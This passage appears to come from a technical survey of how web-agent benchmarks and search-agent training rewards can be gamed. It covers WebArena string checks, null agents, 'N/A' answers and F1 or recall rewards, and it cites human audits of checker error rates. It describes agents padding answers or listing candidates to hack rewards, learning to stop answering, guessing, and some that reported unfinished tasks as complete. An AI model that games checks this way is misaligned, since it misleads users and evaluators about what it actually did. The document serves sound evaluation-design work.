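In one of their examples, though, the instruction contains a required string. The task is to post a question on a forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC", and the code checks for "a car in NYC" in the post and "/f/nyc" in its address. An agent that pastes the whole instruction into the post, including the words "Post to ask", would pass. This is a milder case because the user supplied the wording and the agent still has to find the right forum and publish the post. WebArena's string rules are still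 in use, and *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) lists exact match and must_include among the checks for information-seeking tasks.

A designer can find vulnerable tasks before running any agent by submitting each question as its own answer. If the check accepts it, the task needs a different check or a different question. Deleting the question's words from the agent's answer before checking it would not work, because a comparison question contains its correct answer, which would be deleted too.

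Exact match stops an agent from passing by repeating the question, but the agent can still pick one of the two options at random and be right half the time. Rewording the question can address both problems. "In what year did the older of the two open?" has the reference answer "1883", which does not appear in the question and is much harder to guess. An agent that looks up both dates but compares them wrongly would answer 1889 and fail.

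### Constant answers

An agent that gives the same default answer to every task scores the percentage of tasks whose reference matches that answer. The designer can compute this percentage from the stored references without running an agent. On a set of yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, always answering "yes" scores exactly 50%. Flipping a coin for each question also averages 50%, but the score has a standard deviation of five percentage points on 100 questions. If 70% of the references are "yes", always answering "yes" scores 70%.

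These passes are unearned, although the answers are correct. A constant "0" passes any check on a task whose answer is 0, whereas BenchJack's list of integers passes only a lenient check.

Default answers also make a capable agent look better than it is. Suppose an agent can work out the answers to a share k of the questions and says "yes" to the rest. If the remaining questions are balanced, its score is

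k + (1 − k)/2

An agent that can do half the questions therefore scores 75%. In the other direction, a score of 80% corresponds to k = 0.60.

One remedy is to ask each question in two versions with opposite answers and give credit only if the agent gets both right. For example, the agent could be asked whether a customer received a refund, once for an order with a refund and once for an order without one. An agent that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that guesses each answer at random passes 25% of the time. WebArena's design would make such pairs fairly easy to write. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are instructions with replaceable parts such as the name of a site, so a designer can change one part and keep the rest of the wording.

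For counts, the designer can tabulate the reference answers to see whether 0 or 1 is too common. If so, choosing a different customer or month may produce a less predictable number. Asking for the order numbers as well as the count makes guessing harder, because an agent that guesses "2" would also have to name the two orders.

### WebArena's unachievable tasks

Some WebArena tasks are impossible by design. In one, the agent must find the contact number of OneStopShop, the benchmark's online shop, but the site does not list one. Other tasks are impossible because the user lacks permission or the site lacks a necessary function. Zhou and colleagues store "N/A" as the reference answer for these tasks and expect the agent to give an equivalent response. They borrowed the idea from question-answering research and use it to test whether an agent avoids unfounded claims.

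The success rates in their paper imply that 36 tasks, or 4.4% of the benchmark, are unachievable. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent that does nothing also passes 4.4% of WebArena. The match suggests that this agent passes every unachievable task, because the model grader accepts an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A".

An agent that does nothing would pass 36 WebArena tasks, or 4.4%. That is much lower than the 38% an inactive agent gets on τ-bench's airline tasks, but it was close to the scores of some real agents in 2023. An agent based on Google's text-bison-001 passed 41 WebArena tasks (5.05%). Ten of those were unachievable, so it completed only 31 tasks that were possible.

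If the agent gives an empty reply to the question about the contact number, the user cannot tell whether the shop has no number, the agent gave up or the program crashed. The reply is therefore wrong, and passing it is a false positive. "N/A" is the right answer, but an agent that writes it without opening a page does not deserve to pass, while one that first searches the contact page, the footer and the help section does.

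An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how misleading success on unachievable tasks can be. When told to stop if it believed a task was impossible, GPT-4 passed 28 of the 36 unachievable tasks (78%). But it also called 54.9% of the achievable tasks impossible, or about 426 of 776, so only about 6% of the tasks it called impossible actually were.

ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* describes the problem as high recall but low precision, meaning that the original check rewarded agents for identifying impossible tasks even if they also called many possible ones impossible. Those wrong calls do lower the overall score, because an agent that declares an achievable task impossible loses the chance to complete it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, GPT-4 passed only 16 unachievable tasks, but its passes on achievable tasks rose from about 67 to 101, raising its total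 score from 11.70% to 14.41%.

Replying "N/A" at the start therefore raises an agent's expected score only if the task is more likely to be impossible than the agent is to pass by trying. Impossible tasks make up 4.4% of the benchmark, so most agents would score better by trying. Once an agent is stuck, however, it has little chance of completing the task, so it loses almost nothing by replying "N/A" and passes if the task is impossible. An agent that would otherwise fail all 36 impossible tasks could gain up to 4.4 percentage points just by replying "N/A" whenever it is stuck. Users would be less happy with this rule, because an agent that had only failed to find a button would report that the task could not be done.

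Rejecting empty replies before they reach the grader prevents the clearest false positive, but a premature "N/A" still passes. WebArena Verified requires a specific error code instead of "N/A", and ServiceNow estimates that a guess among M codes is right about one time in M. The designer can also pair an impossible task with a possible one worded the same way, such as asking for the contact numbers of two shops when only one publishes its number. An agent that always replies "N/A" gets the possible task wrong and so fails the pair. The designer needs a record of the pages the agent opened to establish that it searched.

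### Testing with a null agent

A null agent submits a fixed reply without reading the task or using the browser. Its true success rate is 0, so its score equals its false-positive rate, and nobody has to review the passing runs to find the undeserved ones. The test also needs little compute because the agent makes no calls to a language model, although a model grader may still have to judge the reply.

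Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA met this requirement, with a search-engine baseline. As an example of good reporting, they ran an inactive agent on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, and it scored 0%.

A null agent tests only the reply it gives. An empty reply will usually fail on a question whose reference answer is "yes", so a score of 0% doesn't show that the answers are hard to guess. A designer should run separate null agents that reply with nothing, "yes", "no", "0", "1" and "N/A", plus one that repeats the question. The share of tasks that at least one of them passes is an upper limit on what an agent could score by choosing among these replies. Wang and colleagues also include tests with deliberately exploitative agents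 in their pre-release checklist for benchmark designers.

The remedy depends on why the null agent passed. If an empty reply passes, the check has a bug, but if "yes" passes a yes-or-no question, the check is working correctly and the designer has to change the task. Subtracting the null agent's 4.4 points from every other agent's score is a poor fix, because a good agent may have earned some of those passes, for example by searching the shop thoroughly before answering "N/A".

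### Passes that depend on format

An agent that gives a correct duration in both minutes and hours is just avoiding a false negative, but adding a rounded value can introduce a second answer. For example, "12.46 km, or about 12 km" could pass against a reference of 12 km even if the benchmark expected the exact distance. An agent that adds several rounded values is effectively listing candidate answers.

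Units can cause a check to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. The table gives constructed examples for tasks that ask for a distance in kilometres or a date. It uses WebArena's cleaning, and the required-substring column treats the whole reference as one string.

| Reference | Agent's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Required substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 km | yes | fail | pass |
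| 7 km | 7 | yes | fail | fail |
| 7 | 7 miles | no | fail | pass |
| 12/5/2023, meaning 5 December | 12 May 2023 (12/5/2023) | no | fail | pass |

If the reference is a bare number, a substring check accepts that number with any unit, even a wrong one. If the reference includes a unit, the check rejects an answer that omits it. In the last row, the annotator wrote the month first and the agent wrote the day first. The agent found the wrong date, but one of its two forms happens to match the reference.

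Leaving out a unit can also hide a mistake. Suppose a task asks for a company's revenue, and a web page lists it as "5,876" in a table whose heading gives the unit as thousands of dollars. If the annotator stored "5,876" as the reference answer, exact match passes an agent that copied the number without reading the heading and fails one that correctly answered "$5,876,000". The designer should correct the reference answer and state the required unit in the question.

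### Stated instructions and hidden conventions

Following instructions about format and content is part of the task. An agent that writes only "7" when asked for a bare number in kilometres therefore passes legitimately. Zhou and colleagues found that some human testers on WebArena gave a travel distance instead of a travel time, or only a name when the task asked for a name and an email address. These answers were wrong or incomplete, and a more tolerant format rule should not accept them.

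A hidden convention is a requirement that affects the verdict but isn't stated in the task. Zhu and colleagues mention MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems whose answer parser is written for answers that start with "Answer:". Two agents can solve the same problems and get different scores if only one agent's developer has read the scoring code. That agent's correct answers should pass, but rejecting the other agent's correct answers is unfair. The remedy is to accept them or tell both agents the rule.

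A prompt that reveals the convention can therefore raise a score without making the agent any better at browsing. Suppose an agent finds the right answer on 40% of tasks and writes 80% of those answers in an accepted form. Ignoring false positives, it scores 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. If a new prompt raises the 80% to 95%, the score rises to 38%, although the agent still finds the right answer on 40% of tasks. With the old prompt, it would have to find the right answer on 47.5% of tasks to score 38%.

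Telling GPT-3.5 that it could report a task as impossible had a similar effect. In the version that did not reason step by step before acting, the instruction raised the total score from 5.10% to 6.41%. Success on achievable tasks stayed at 4.90%, while passes on unachievable tasks rose from 3 to 14 out of 36. Nearly all the improvement came from stopping more often where stopping was the expected response, so the higher total does not show that GPT-3.5 became better at using websites. The instruction is still reasonable, and the human testers received largely the same guidelines.

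A prompt for a particular website can both help an agent find the answer, for example by explaining how a shop's reports work, and help it pass the check, for example by specifying how to write a date. An overall score cannot separate the two effects. Andreux and colleagues gave their agent, Surfer 2, short prompts for different categories of WebArena task to improve grounding and consistency, loosely modelling them on OpenAI's prompts for individual sites. Format advice should matter less for Surfer 2 than for agents scored by string rules, because model graders judged its answers.

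The simplest way to remove a hidden convention is to state it in the task. In WebArena Verified, ServiceNow adds the required structure to the instruction. Task 107 asks for the monthly count of successful orders from May to December 2022, then tells the agent to return a list in which each item has a "month" field and a "count" field. Every agent gets these format requirements, whatever its developer knows about the scoring code.

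Even a detailed instruction may leave some choices open, such as whether to write "Dec" or "December" in Task 107. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows the code passing an agent that mixed abbreviated and full month names on a similar task. The designer specifies the structure the code needs and accepts any equivalent way of writing the values.

When a new prompt raises an agent's score on an existing benchmark, a developer can estimate how much of the gain comes from format. A person or a separate program rewrites the final answers from the old and new prompts in the accepted form, without changing any values or seeing the references, and the developer scores them again. If the gap between the prompts disappears, the new prompt mainly improved the format. If most of it remains, the agent is finding more right answers or making better guesses, and a reviewer has to read the runs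 to tell which.

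## String checks as training rewards for search agents

In reinforcement learning, the training program has the agent try the same question several times, scores each attempt with the answer check, and adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a hard question. Fifteen give a single wrong name, and one lists five names and passes because the right one is among them. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the average is 1/16. The list is 15/16 above average and each of the others is 1/16 below, so the agent becomes more likely to list names. This risk is greatest on hard questions, where a false positive may be the only pass.

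GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the group average in this way. PPO, also common, compares it with a learned prediction instead, but an undeserved pass has the same effect.

Most of the agents below search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, not live websites. They write queries, read the returned passages, and put a final answer between two markers. The check covers only the text between the markers.

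### Exact match, inclusion and F1

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the agent a reward of 1 if its answer equals the reference and 0 if it doesn't. They added no reward for format because the agent already followed the required structure. They also didn't train a neural network to produce the reward, because that takes more computation and language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, on questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

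On seven datasets, the better 7B agent averaged 43.1% by exact match, compared with 30.4% for a model of the same size that retrieved passages only once. Jin and colleagues also found that the agent's responses got shorter over the first 100 training steps, as it dropped filler words, and then longer as it searched more. These lengths include the reasoning and the retrieved passages, so they don't show how the length of the final answers changed.

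In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained their agent in two stages. The first rewarded it for searching and for following the format, regardless of its answer. The second used 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and its reward was the answer's token F1, with 2 subtracted if the format was wrong. They then repeated the training with two other rewards, exact match and an inclusion check, each worth 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The table shows their average results, in percent, over those two datasets and Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions.

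| Reward in training | Exact-match score | Inclusion score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.3 | 39.7 | 3.4 |
| Inclusion | 50.5 | 59.5 | 9.0 |
| Token F1 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 7.6 |

Training on F1 worked slightly better than training on inclusion and much better than training on exact match. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match may be too strict for open-ended questions. But strict scoring at test time can't explain the result on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the agent trained on exact match scored 29.0% by both exact match and inclusion. It lost no points there for adding words to correct answers, so it must have found or given fewer answers. On HotpotQA, the same agent scored only 3.4 points below the F1 agent by inclusion.

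Song and colleagues also report that the inclusion reward often led to long responses with unnecessary information around the correct answer. They give no counts, but the last column of the table allows an estimate because it measures answers that contain the reference plus other text. These make up about 15% of the inclusion-trained agent's passes, compared with 13% for the F1 agent and 9% for the exact-match agent, so the padding in the final agent was modest. One likely reason is the format rule, which allows only a short final answer between the markers. Song and colleagues tightened this rule whenever they noticed an exploit.

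In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) avoided the cost of a search engine during training by having a second language model write the search results. They chose F1 as the reward because exact match "often led to reward hacking" in preliminary experiments, with the agent writing very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. Strict equality can't reward this, so the check they called exact match probably tested only whether the response contained the correct answer. The evidence is anecdotal because they report no answer lengths and no scores for the rejected reward.

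F1 then became the usual choice. *R-Search* (2025) adopts it as "moderately strict", and *ReSearch* (2025) combines it with a reward for correct format.

### A controlled comparison

These papers differ in their data, prompts and algorithms, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Search-R1 set-up and changed one part at a time. They used PPO to train agents with three rewards: exact match, F1, and a version of F1 that subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches and 0.1 if it gives no answer. The table shows the average score for each reward over seven datasets, in percent.

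| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Agents trained with plain F1 did worse than those trained with exact match, even when F1 was the test score. Song and colleagues found F1 better than exact match, but their F1 reward included a large penalty for a missing or badly formatted answer, so it resembles the last row of the table more than the first. Penalized F1 beat exact match in both studies. For 7B agents, the lead was 21 points when scored by inclusion in one study and less than one point when scored by exact match in the other.

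The lead also depends on the training algorithm. When Xu and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, the choice between the two rewards made almost no difference. The 7B agent scored 43.7% with exact match and 44.2% with penalized F1, and the 3B agent scored 32.8% and 33.1%. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), another controlled study, found that giving agents a more complete collection of documents raised scores more than changing the training algorithm did.

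### Agents that stop answering

The F1 agents of Xu and colleagues did badly because their training collapsed. The training curves show sharp drops in the score alongside drops in the share of questions the agents answered, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed roughly stable. That accuracy should have risen if the agents had held back only when unsure, so they seem to have stopped answering questions they could have got right.

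Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the agent can skip answering without losing reward. This is also true under exact match, and F1 gives the agent more reason to answer because a partly wrong answer can still earn something. The explanation therefore covers why the agent could stop answering, but not why it did so under F1 and not under exact match in the same set-up.

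Agents can also learn to abstain when the reward is exact match instead of F1. In an earlier experiment, Xu and colleagues used exact match with a prompt that told the agent to reason before every action. That training run also collapsed. The agent had begun to produce more and more reasoning markers, and in an example from late in the run, it refused to answer a question it could have answered. Changing the prompt prevented the collapse, even though the reward stayed the same.

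Once an agent has almost stopped answering, nearly every attempt earns zero, so training has little to reinforce. The 0.1 penalty makes a wrong answer score higher than no answer, which removed the collapse in the training curves. Xu and colleagues didn't test exact match with the same penalties, so some of the improvement may come from the penalties rather than from F1.

Other projects use similar rules. *MemSearcher* (2025) gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer whose F1 is zero, but leaves low positive F1 scores unchanged. As a result, if the reference is one word, a 20-word answer that includes it receives 2/21, or about 0.095, which is less than a short wrong answer receives. *SimpleDeepSearcher* (2025) subtracts 2 from the F1 reward if the agent gives no marked answer, writes gibberish or invents search results.

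All these rules encourage guessing. An agent that has searched and found nothing scores better by guessing an answer than by saying so, and a user can't tell the guess from a researched answer.

### Longer answers and lists

Under F1, an unsure agent gains by listing two candidates if the second is more than half as likely as the first. Xu and colleagues measured answer length over the first 250 steps, before any collapse, but don't specify whether they counted words or tokens. The mean was 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under exact match, and 90% of answers were no longer than 4 and 3 respectively. Answers were slightly longer under F1, as predicted, but the extra text could be second candidates, fuller names or short phrases, because they don't report what it was.

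*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of padding. They trained a 7B agent using token recall as the reward, which is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. As with a substring check, adding text never lowers the score. The agent learned to add a lot of irrelevant information. In the training curves, its answers grew much longer, while a model grader's score for them fell well below those of agents trained with other rewards.

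They then subtracted a length penalty. If the answer is L times as long as the reference, the penalty is

0.2 × log₂(L/8)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8. This kept answers much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the agent still exploited the reward by enumerating possible answers within the limit. They give no count of these lists.

The exploit is easy to predict from the formula. With a one-word reference, the first eight words of an answer carry no penalty. An agent with eight equally likely one-word candidates would have an average recall of 1/8 if it gave one of them and 1 if it gave all eight. Giving sixteen candidates would incur a penalty of only 0.2. Even an answer of thousands of words receives a reward of 0.2 if it contains the reference, because the penalty is capped at 0.8. A penalty that started just above the reference's own length would stop agents from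 adding candidates without penalty, but it would also penalize correct answers that use a fuller name.

Some projects also apply a string check to the agent's notes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes AutoRefine, which gives a reward if the agent's summary of the retrieved documents contains the reference answer. An agent could earn this reward by copying every passage into its summary, though the survey reports no case of this.

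| Reward | Exploit to expect | What researchers observed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Terse answers in the reference's style | Shorter answers than under F1 | Length statistics (Xu and colleagues) |
| Exact match | Abstention, if a wrong answer also earns 0 | Refusals late in one training run | Printed example (Xu and colleagues) |
| Inclusion | Long answers and lists | Long answers with extraneous text | Anecdote (Song and colleagues) |
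| Token F1 | Two close candidates | Slightly longer answers | Length statistics; none on listing |
| Token F1 | Abstention, if a wrong answer also earns 0 | A falling share of questions answered | Training curves (Xu and colleagues) |
| Token recall | Unlimited padding | Much longer answers | Training curves (Wu and colleagues) |
| Recall with length penalty | Lists up to the free length | Lists | Anecdote (Wu and colleagues) |

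### Training and testing on the same rule

An agent can also score higher after training without exploiting an error in the check. An agent rewarded for exact match learns to answer in two or three words, as the reference does, so its score rises on every benchmark that uses exact match, even for questions it could already answer. Jin and colleagues trained and tested with exact match, so their results include this gain.

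In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored the released Search-R1 agent by exact match and by a more lenient check. The lenient check passes an answer that contains a reference answer as a run of whole words. Otherwise, a model grader, Claude 3 Haiku, decides whether the answer contains one. For comparison, they tested an untrained 7B model that received three passages from a single search. All scores are percentages.

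| Dataset | Exact match: Search-R1 | Exact match: untrained | Lenient: Search-R1 | Lenient: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.2 | 5.8 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| TriviaQA | 64.0 | 33.8 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| PopQA | 46.8 | 20.3 | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| HotpotQA | 43.5 | 13.6 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 38.4 | 7.8 | 51.6 | 40.1 |
| MuSiQue | 20.6 | 2.0 | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 13.9 | 52.7 | 48.5 |

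Under the lenient check, Search-R1's average lead over the untrained model shrinks from 29.7 points to 4.2. The untrained model is ahead on the first three datasets, whose questions usually need one fact, so most of Search-R1's gain there probably came from answer style. On the other three, whose questions need several facts, Search-R1 still leads by 8 to 15.5 points, which suggests that training also made it better at searching.

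The lenient check passes an answer that names several candidates if one of them is correct, so it may overstate the accuracy of a wordy untrained model. The trained model's true lead could therefore be larger than 4.2 points.

The prompt changes the result too. Jin and colleagues tested the same kind of untrained system as Jiang and colleagues, with the same retriever, copy of Wikipedia and number of passages. Its average exact-match score over these six datasets was 32.0% in Jin and colleagues' tests and 13.9% in Jiang and colleagues'. The instructions about how to answer probably account for most of that difference. Search-R1's exact-match lead over an untrained model is about 11 points in Jin and colleagues' paper and 30 in Jiang and colleagues'.

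Human labels are consistent with this. Annotators reviewed 1,000 answers for Jiang and colleagues. Of the answers they judged correct, the lenient check passed 96.4% and exact match passed 15.8%. The 15.8% figure can't apply to Search-R1, whose exact-match score is 83% of its lenient score. For the untrained model, that share is only 29%. Training an agent on exact match greatly lowers the check's false-negative rate for that agent, but the rate stays high for the models it is compared with.

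A trained agent's lead can also grow under a model grader. Song and colleagues compared their Llama-based agent with ReARTeR, a method that explores many reasoning paths at test time, built on the same model. On HotpotQA, their agent led by 22.4 points under the inclusion check and by 31.2 when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the lead grew from 12.4 to 26.4 points, mainly because the grader gave ReARTeR a much lower score than the inclusion check did.

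Researchers can test agents with a different kind of check from the one used in training. *SearchGym* (2026) trains on token F1 and tests with a model grader. MemSearcher and ZeroSearch train on F1 and test by exact match, a smaller change because both rules favour short answers that copy the reference's wording. Wu and colleagues report their main results as token recall, which one of their own agents had learned to exploit, although the agents in those results were trained on a different reward.

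### Model graders as rewards

Wu and colleagues settled on a model grader, Qwen2.5-72B, which gives each answer 0 or 1. In their training curves, the resulting agent scored 34.71 points above the one trained on recall and 19.48 above the one with the length penalty. But a Qwen 72B model also produced these scores, so the evaluation again used the same rule as the reward. Given the large gap and the visible padding, much of the improvement is probably real, but a different grader or human judges would have to confirm its size.

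Jiang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a check's errors. Their system, s3, trains only the searcher, and a separate, frozen model writes the answer. The searcher can't earn reward by changing the answer's style, so a stricter check hurts mainly by rejecting correct answers. The table shows the scores, in percent, after training with each of four rewards.

| Reward in training | General questions | Medical questions |
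|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.5 | 70.3 |
| Whole-word inclusion | 57.1 | 74.3 |
| Inclusion, then model grader | 58.9 | 76.6 |
| Model grader alone | 59.6 | 77.3 |

Most of the improvement over exact match comes from switching to inclusion, which takes almost no compute. Using the grader on every answer was slightly better than combining it with the inclusion check, but Jiang and colleagues considered it too expensive for training at scale. They also removed all yes-or-no and true-or-false questions from the training data, because the inclusion check ignores negation.

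Each training step of s3 took 5.7 minutes, compared with 1.8 for Search-R1, because a language model had to write every answer and grade some of them. But s3 needed only about 20 steps, so its whole run took 114 minutes, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1.

*SearchArt* (2026) also tries rules first, including exact match, numerical comparison and set equality, and calls a grader when they are inconclusive. The paper describes the rules as precise but limited, and the grader as flexible but less stable. The rules avoid fewer grader calls when the agent is often wrong, so a weak agent needs the grader most. In a run like R1-Searcher's second stage, with 8,148 questions and 16 attempts at each, the agent produces about 130,000 answers. If the rules settled 40% of them, the grader would still have to read about 78,000.

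The grader's prompt determines whether an agent can still earn reward by listing several answers. Jiang and colleagues ask the grader only whether the response contains a reference answer, so a grader that follows the prompt literally would accept "Paris or Lyon" when the reference is "Paris". *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) uses a grader after exact match fails, and accepts extra text only if it doesn't conflict with the correct answer. This rule should reject a second city but allow an explanation.

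Recent projects add conditions on the agent's behaviour to the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes its grader's reward as noisy, gives a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls, so the agent can't earn it by answering from memory. It subtracts 0.1 if the agent uses up its budget without answering. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a bonus for searching but multiplies it by the answer's grade, so a completely wrong answer gets no bonus. Grades go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and even a "minimally correct" answer gets some of the bonus.

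*MMSearch-R1* (2025) uses exact match and reduces the reward for a correct answer if the agent searched, to discourage unnecessary searches. Suppose a search reduced the reward by 10%, and an agent was right 70% of the time with a search and 65% without one. Ignoring the reward for format, its average reward would be 0.63 with a search and 0.65 without. The agent would learn to skip the search, even though it would then be wrong more often.

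## Error rates found by human review

Reviewers can measure a check's error rate by judging the same runs and comparing their verdicts with the check's. The measured error rate depends heavily on whether they review the accepted runs, the rejected runs or both.

### Precision and recall of a check

For a check, precision is the share of accepted runs that people also judge successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that the check accepts. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall. If the check and the reviewers both accept T runs, the check accepts T/precision runs in total and the reviewers accept T/recall. Dividing the first by the second gives

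reported successes / true successes = recall / precision

A benchmark score understates an agent's success rate whenever the check's recall is lower than its precision. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, and the check accepts 30 runs, of which 24 are real successes. Precision is 80% and recall is 60%. The check wrongly accepts 6 runs but wrongly rejects 16, so the agent scores 30% instead of 40%.

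*AgentRewardBench* could detect both false positives and false negatives because experts reviewed all 1,302 runs, whether or not the benchmark's own rules had accepted them. The runs came from agents based on four language models, and the experts also recorded side effects and repetitive behaviour. Gan and colleagues cite it for the finding that rule-based evaluation can underreport success. Underreporting means that false negatives outnumbered false positives, making recall lower than precision, but false positives could still have been common.

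Precision is hard to compare between benchmarks because it depends on how often agents succeed. A check with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 15% has 85% recall for every agent, but its precision is 99% for an agent that truly succeeds on 80% of tasks and 47% for one that succeeds on 5%. Low precision on a hard benchmark may reflect weak agents rather than a lenient check.

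Many rules in these benchmarks also check URLs or the state of a site, so an overall error rate for rule-based evaluation isn't the error rate of exact-match or required-substring checks alone.

### The WebArena-Lite audit

Gan and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, in four settings with one attempt per task. The agent always kept structured notes on what it had done, and in two settings it also received a written guide to the relevant pages and form fields. It could take at most 15 or 25 actions.

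Reviewers read all 468 runs that WebArena's evaluator had rejected and found that 47 had succeeded.

| Setting | Accepted by the check | Successes after review | Recovered | Share of successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 | 15.5% |
| Notes and guide, 15 steps | 49 | 61 | 12 | 19.7% |
| Notes, 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 | 24.6% |
| Notes and guide, 25 steps | 51 | 63 | 12 | 19.0% |

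Counting the recovered runs as successes raises the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The agent failed far more often than it succeeded, so the check missed about a fifth of the successes even though nine in ten of its rejections were right. The differences between settings may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for 14 misses among 57 successes runs from about 15% to 37%.

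The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the recorded pages or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra words, and any order if the task didn't specify one. They did not accept half-finished forms or answers the agent inferred without evidence from a page. In task 149, for example, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped before running it, so the reviewers kept the run as a failure even though the agent's notes recorded substantial progress.

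In the setting with the guide and 25 steps, 102 runs still counted as failures after review, and in seven of them the agent had recorded the task as fully complete. The reviewers therefore gave more weight to the state of the site, the screenshots and the results of each action than to the agent's notes.

The 47 recoveries include successful changes to a site that the final rule had missed and correct results followed by a stop action in the wrong format, not only errors in comparing answers. Tasks that only asked for information made up 20 of the 57 corrected successes in one 25-step setting and 18 of the 63 in the other. The false-negative rate for answer strings alone could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in the table.

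The labels also involve some judgement. A second reviewer looked at ambiguous cases, but Gan and colleagues report no agreement rate. The review tool showed the original verdict and an automatic summary of the failure, which could have influenced reviewers in borderline cases. Hiding both until the reviewer had decided would have avoided this.

### How many false passes could the audit have missed?

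Because the reviewers read only rejected runs, their corrections could only raise a score. The audit also held rejected runs to a stricter standard than accepted ones. Reviewers required supporting evidence from a page before changing a failure to a success, but nobody looked for such evidence in the runs the check had accepted.

The check may well have accepted some runs that should not have passed. Among the 102 failures in the strongest setting, reviewers classified 13 as premature answers, six as wrong values or entities and three as unsupported guesses. An agent that answers too early or guesses will sometimes be right, and the check would then accept its answer. Gan and colleagues also flag at least one task in which changes left by an earlier run may have helped the agent, and a guide that nearly revealed an intermediate answer.

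The check may also have accepted some failed runs, but it would have overstated the agent's success only if these outnumbered the successes it missed. With notes and 25 steps, it accepted 43 runs and missed 14 successes, so more than 14 of the 43, or about a third, would have to be failures. With notes and 15 steps, the threshold was more than nine of 49, or about 18%. The check probably understated success in all four settings, but by less than the table suggests if it accepted any failures.

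Reviewers can estimate both of a check's error rates by reading a modest sample of the runs it accepted and the runs it rejected. Suppose a check accepts 740 of 2,000 runs. Reviewers read 100 accepted runs and find eight that should have failed, then read 100 rejected runs and find ten that should have passed. Scaled up to all 2,000 runs, that gives about 681 correct passes and 126 missed successes, or 807 successes in total. The estimated false-negative rate is 126/807, or 15.6%. The other 1,193 runs are failures, of which the check accepted about 59, so the estimated false-positive rate is 5.0%.

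The counts must be scaled up because the two samples are the same size but the groups they came from are not. Without scaling, the 92 deserved passes and ten missed successes would give a false-negative rate of only 10/102, or 9.8%.

### Reviews that included accepted runs

*OSWorld-Verified*, a revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, uses scripts to inspect what an agent has done. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators audited every run that the scripts had accepted and found no false positives. They then reviewed the rejected runs and found successes among them. Their judgements were checked for consistency.

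In one false negative, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few names, including "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg". In another, the task description was ambiguous, and the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D while the script checked only column C. A script also failed an agent for using shell commands instead of the graphical interface.

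The lack of false positives from those scripts is encouraging, but it is little evidence that required-substring checks are reliable. A long answer can easily contain the right number by accident, while an agent is unlikely to create the right file that way.

The review also changed the interpretation of results from the researchers' automatic verifier. The verifier had low precision when measured against the scripts' verdicts, meaning that the scripts had rejected many of the runs it accepted. *Agentic Reward Modeling* attributes this to errors in the scripts, not to a bias in the verifier. A developer who tests a model grader against an exact-match check can likewise underestimate the grader, because its measured accuracy falls each time it correctly accepts an answer that exact match rejected.

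A reviewer who looks only at the final result can miss a false pass. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a paper on choosing how to represent pages for web agents, checked whether agents' successes came from their own actions. Six runs had passed because of changes that had accumulated on the site. The site was in the right state at the end of each run, so a reviewer who saw only the last page would also have passed them. Counting the six as failures reversed one of the paper's verdicts. This problem matters most for tasks that change a site, but an agent can also report a value that an earlier run left behind.

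The same audit found no such passes in 37 WebArena episodes. Even if the audit missed no cases, the true share could be as high as about 8%, because the sample is small. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* describes its count as a lower bound.

### The 1.4–5.2% overestimate for WebArena

Contrary to the WebArena-Lite audit, Zhu and colleagues concluded that WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%. Across all 812 tasks, that would mean about 11 to 42 more wrong passes than wrong rejections.

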